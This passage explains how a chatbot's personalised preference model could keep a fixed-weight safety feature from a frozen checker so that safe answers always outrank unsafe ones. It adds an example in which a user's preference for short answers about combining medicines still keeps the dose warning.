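Shared features and personal weights could provide a safety guarantee, since Barreto and colleagues note that designers can add their own features, such as safety. A frozen safety checker could supply that feature, with the same weight for every user. If the penalty for unsafe answers were larger than any possible difference in personal taste, every safe answer would rank above every unsafe one, as with safety preferences shared by a whole crowd. The guarantee depends on the checker recognising unsafe answers and the chatbot having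 a safe answer to offer.

Length can still affect safety. If Omar asks whether he can take two medicines together, the shortest answer may leave out a warning about the dose. His preference for short answers should determine how much explanation comes with the warning, but the warning should appear in both his answer and Ines's.
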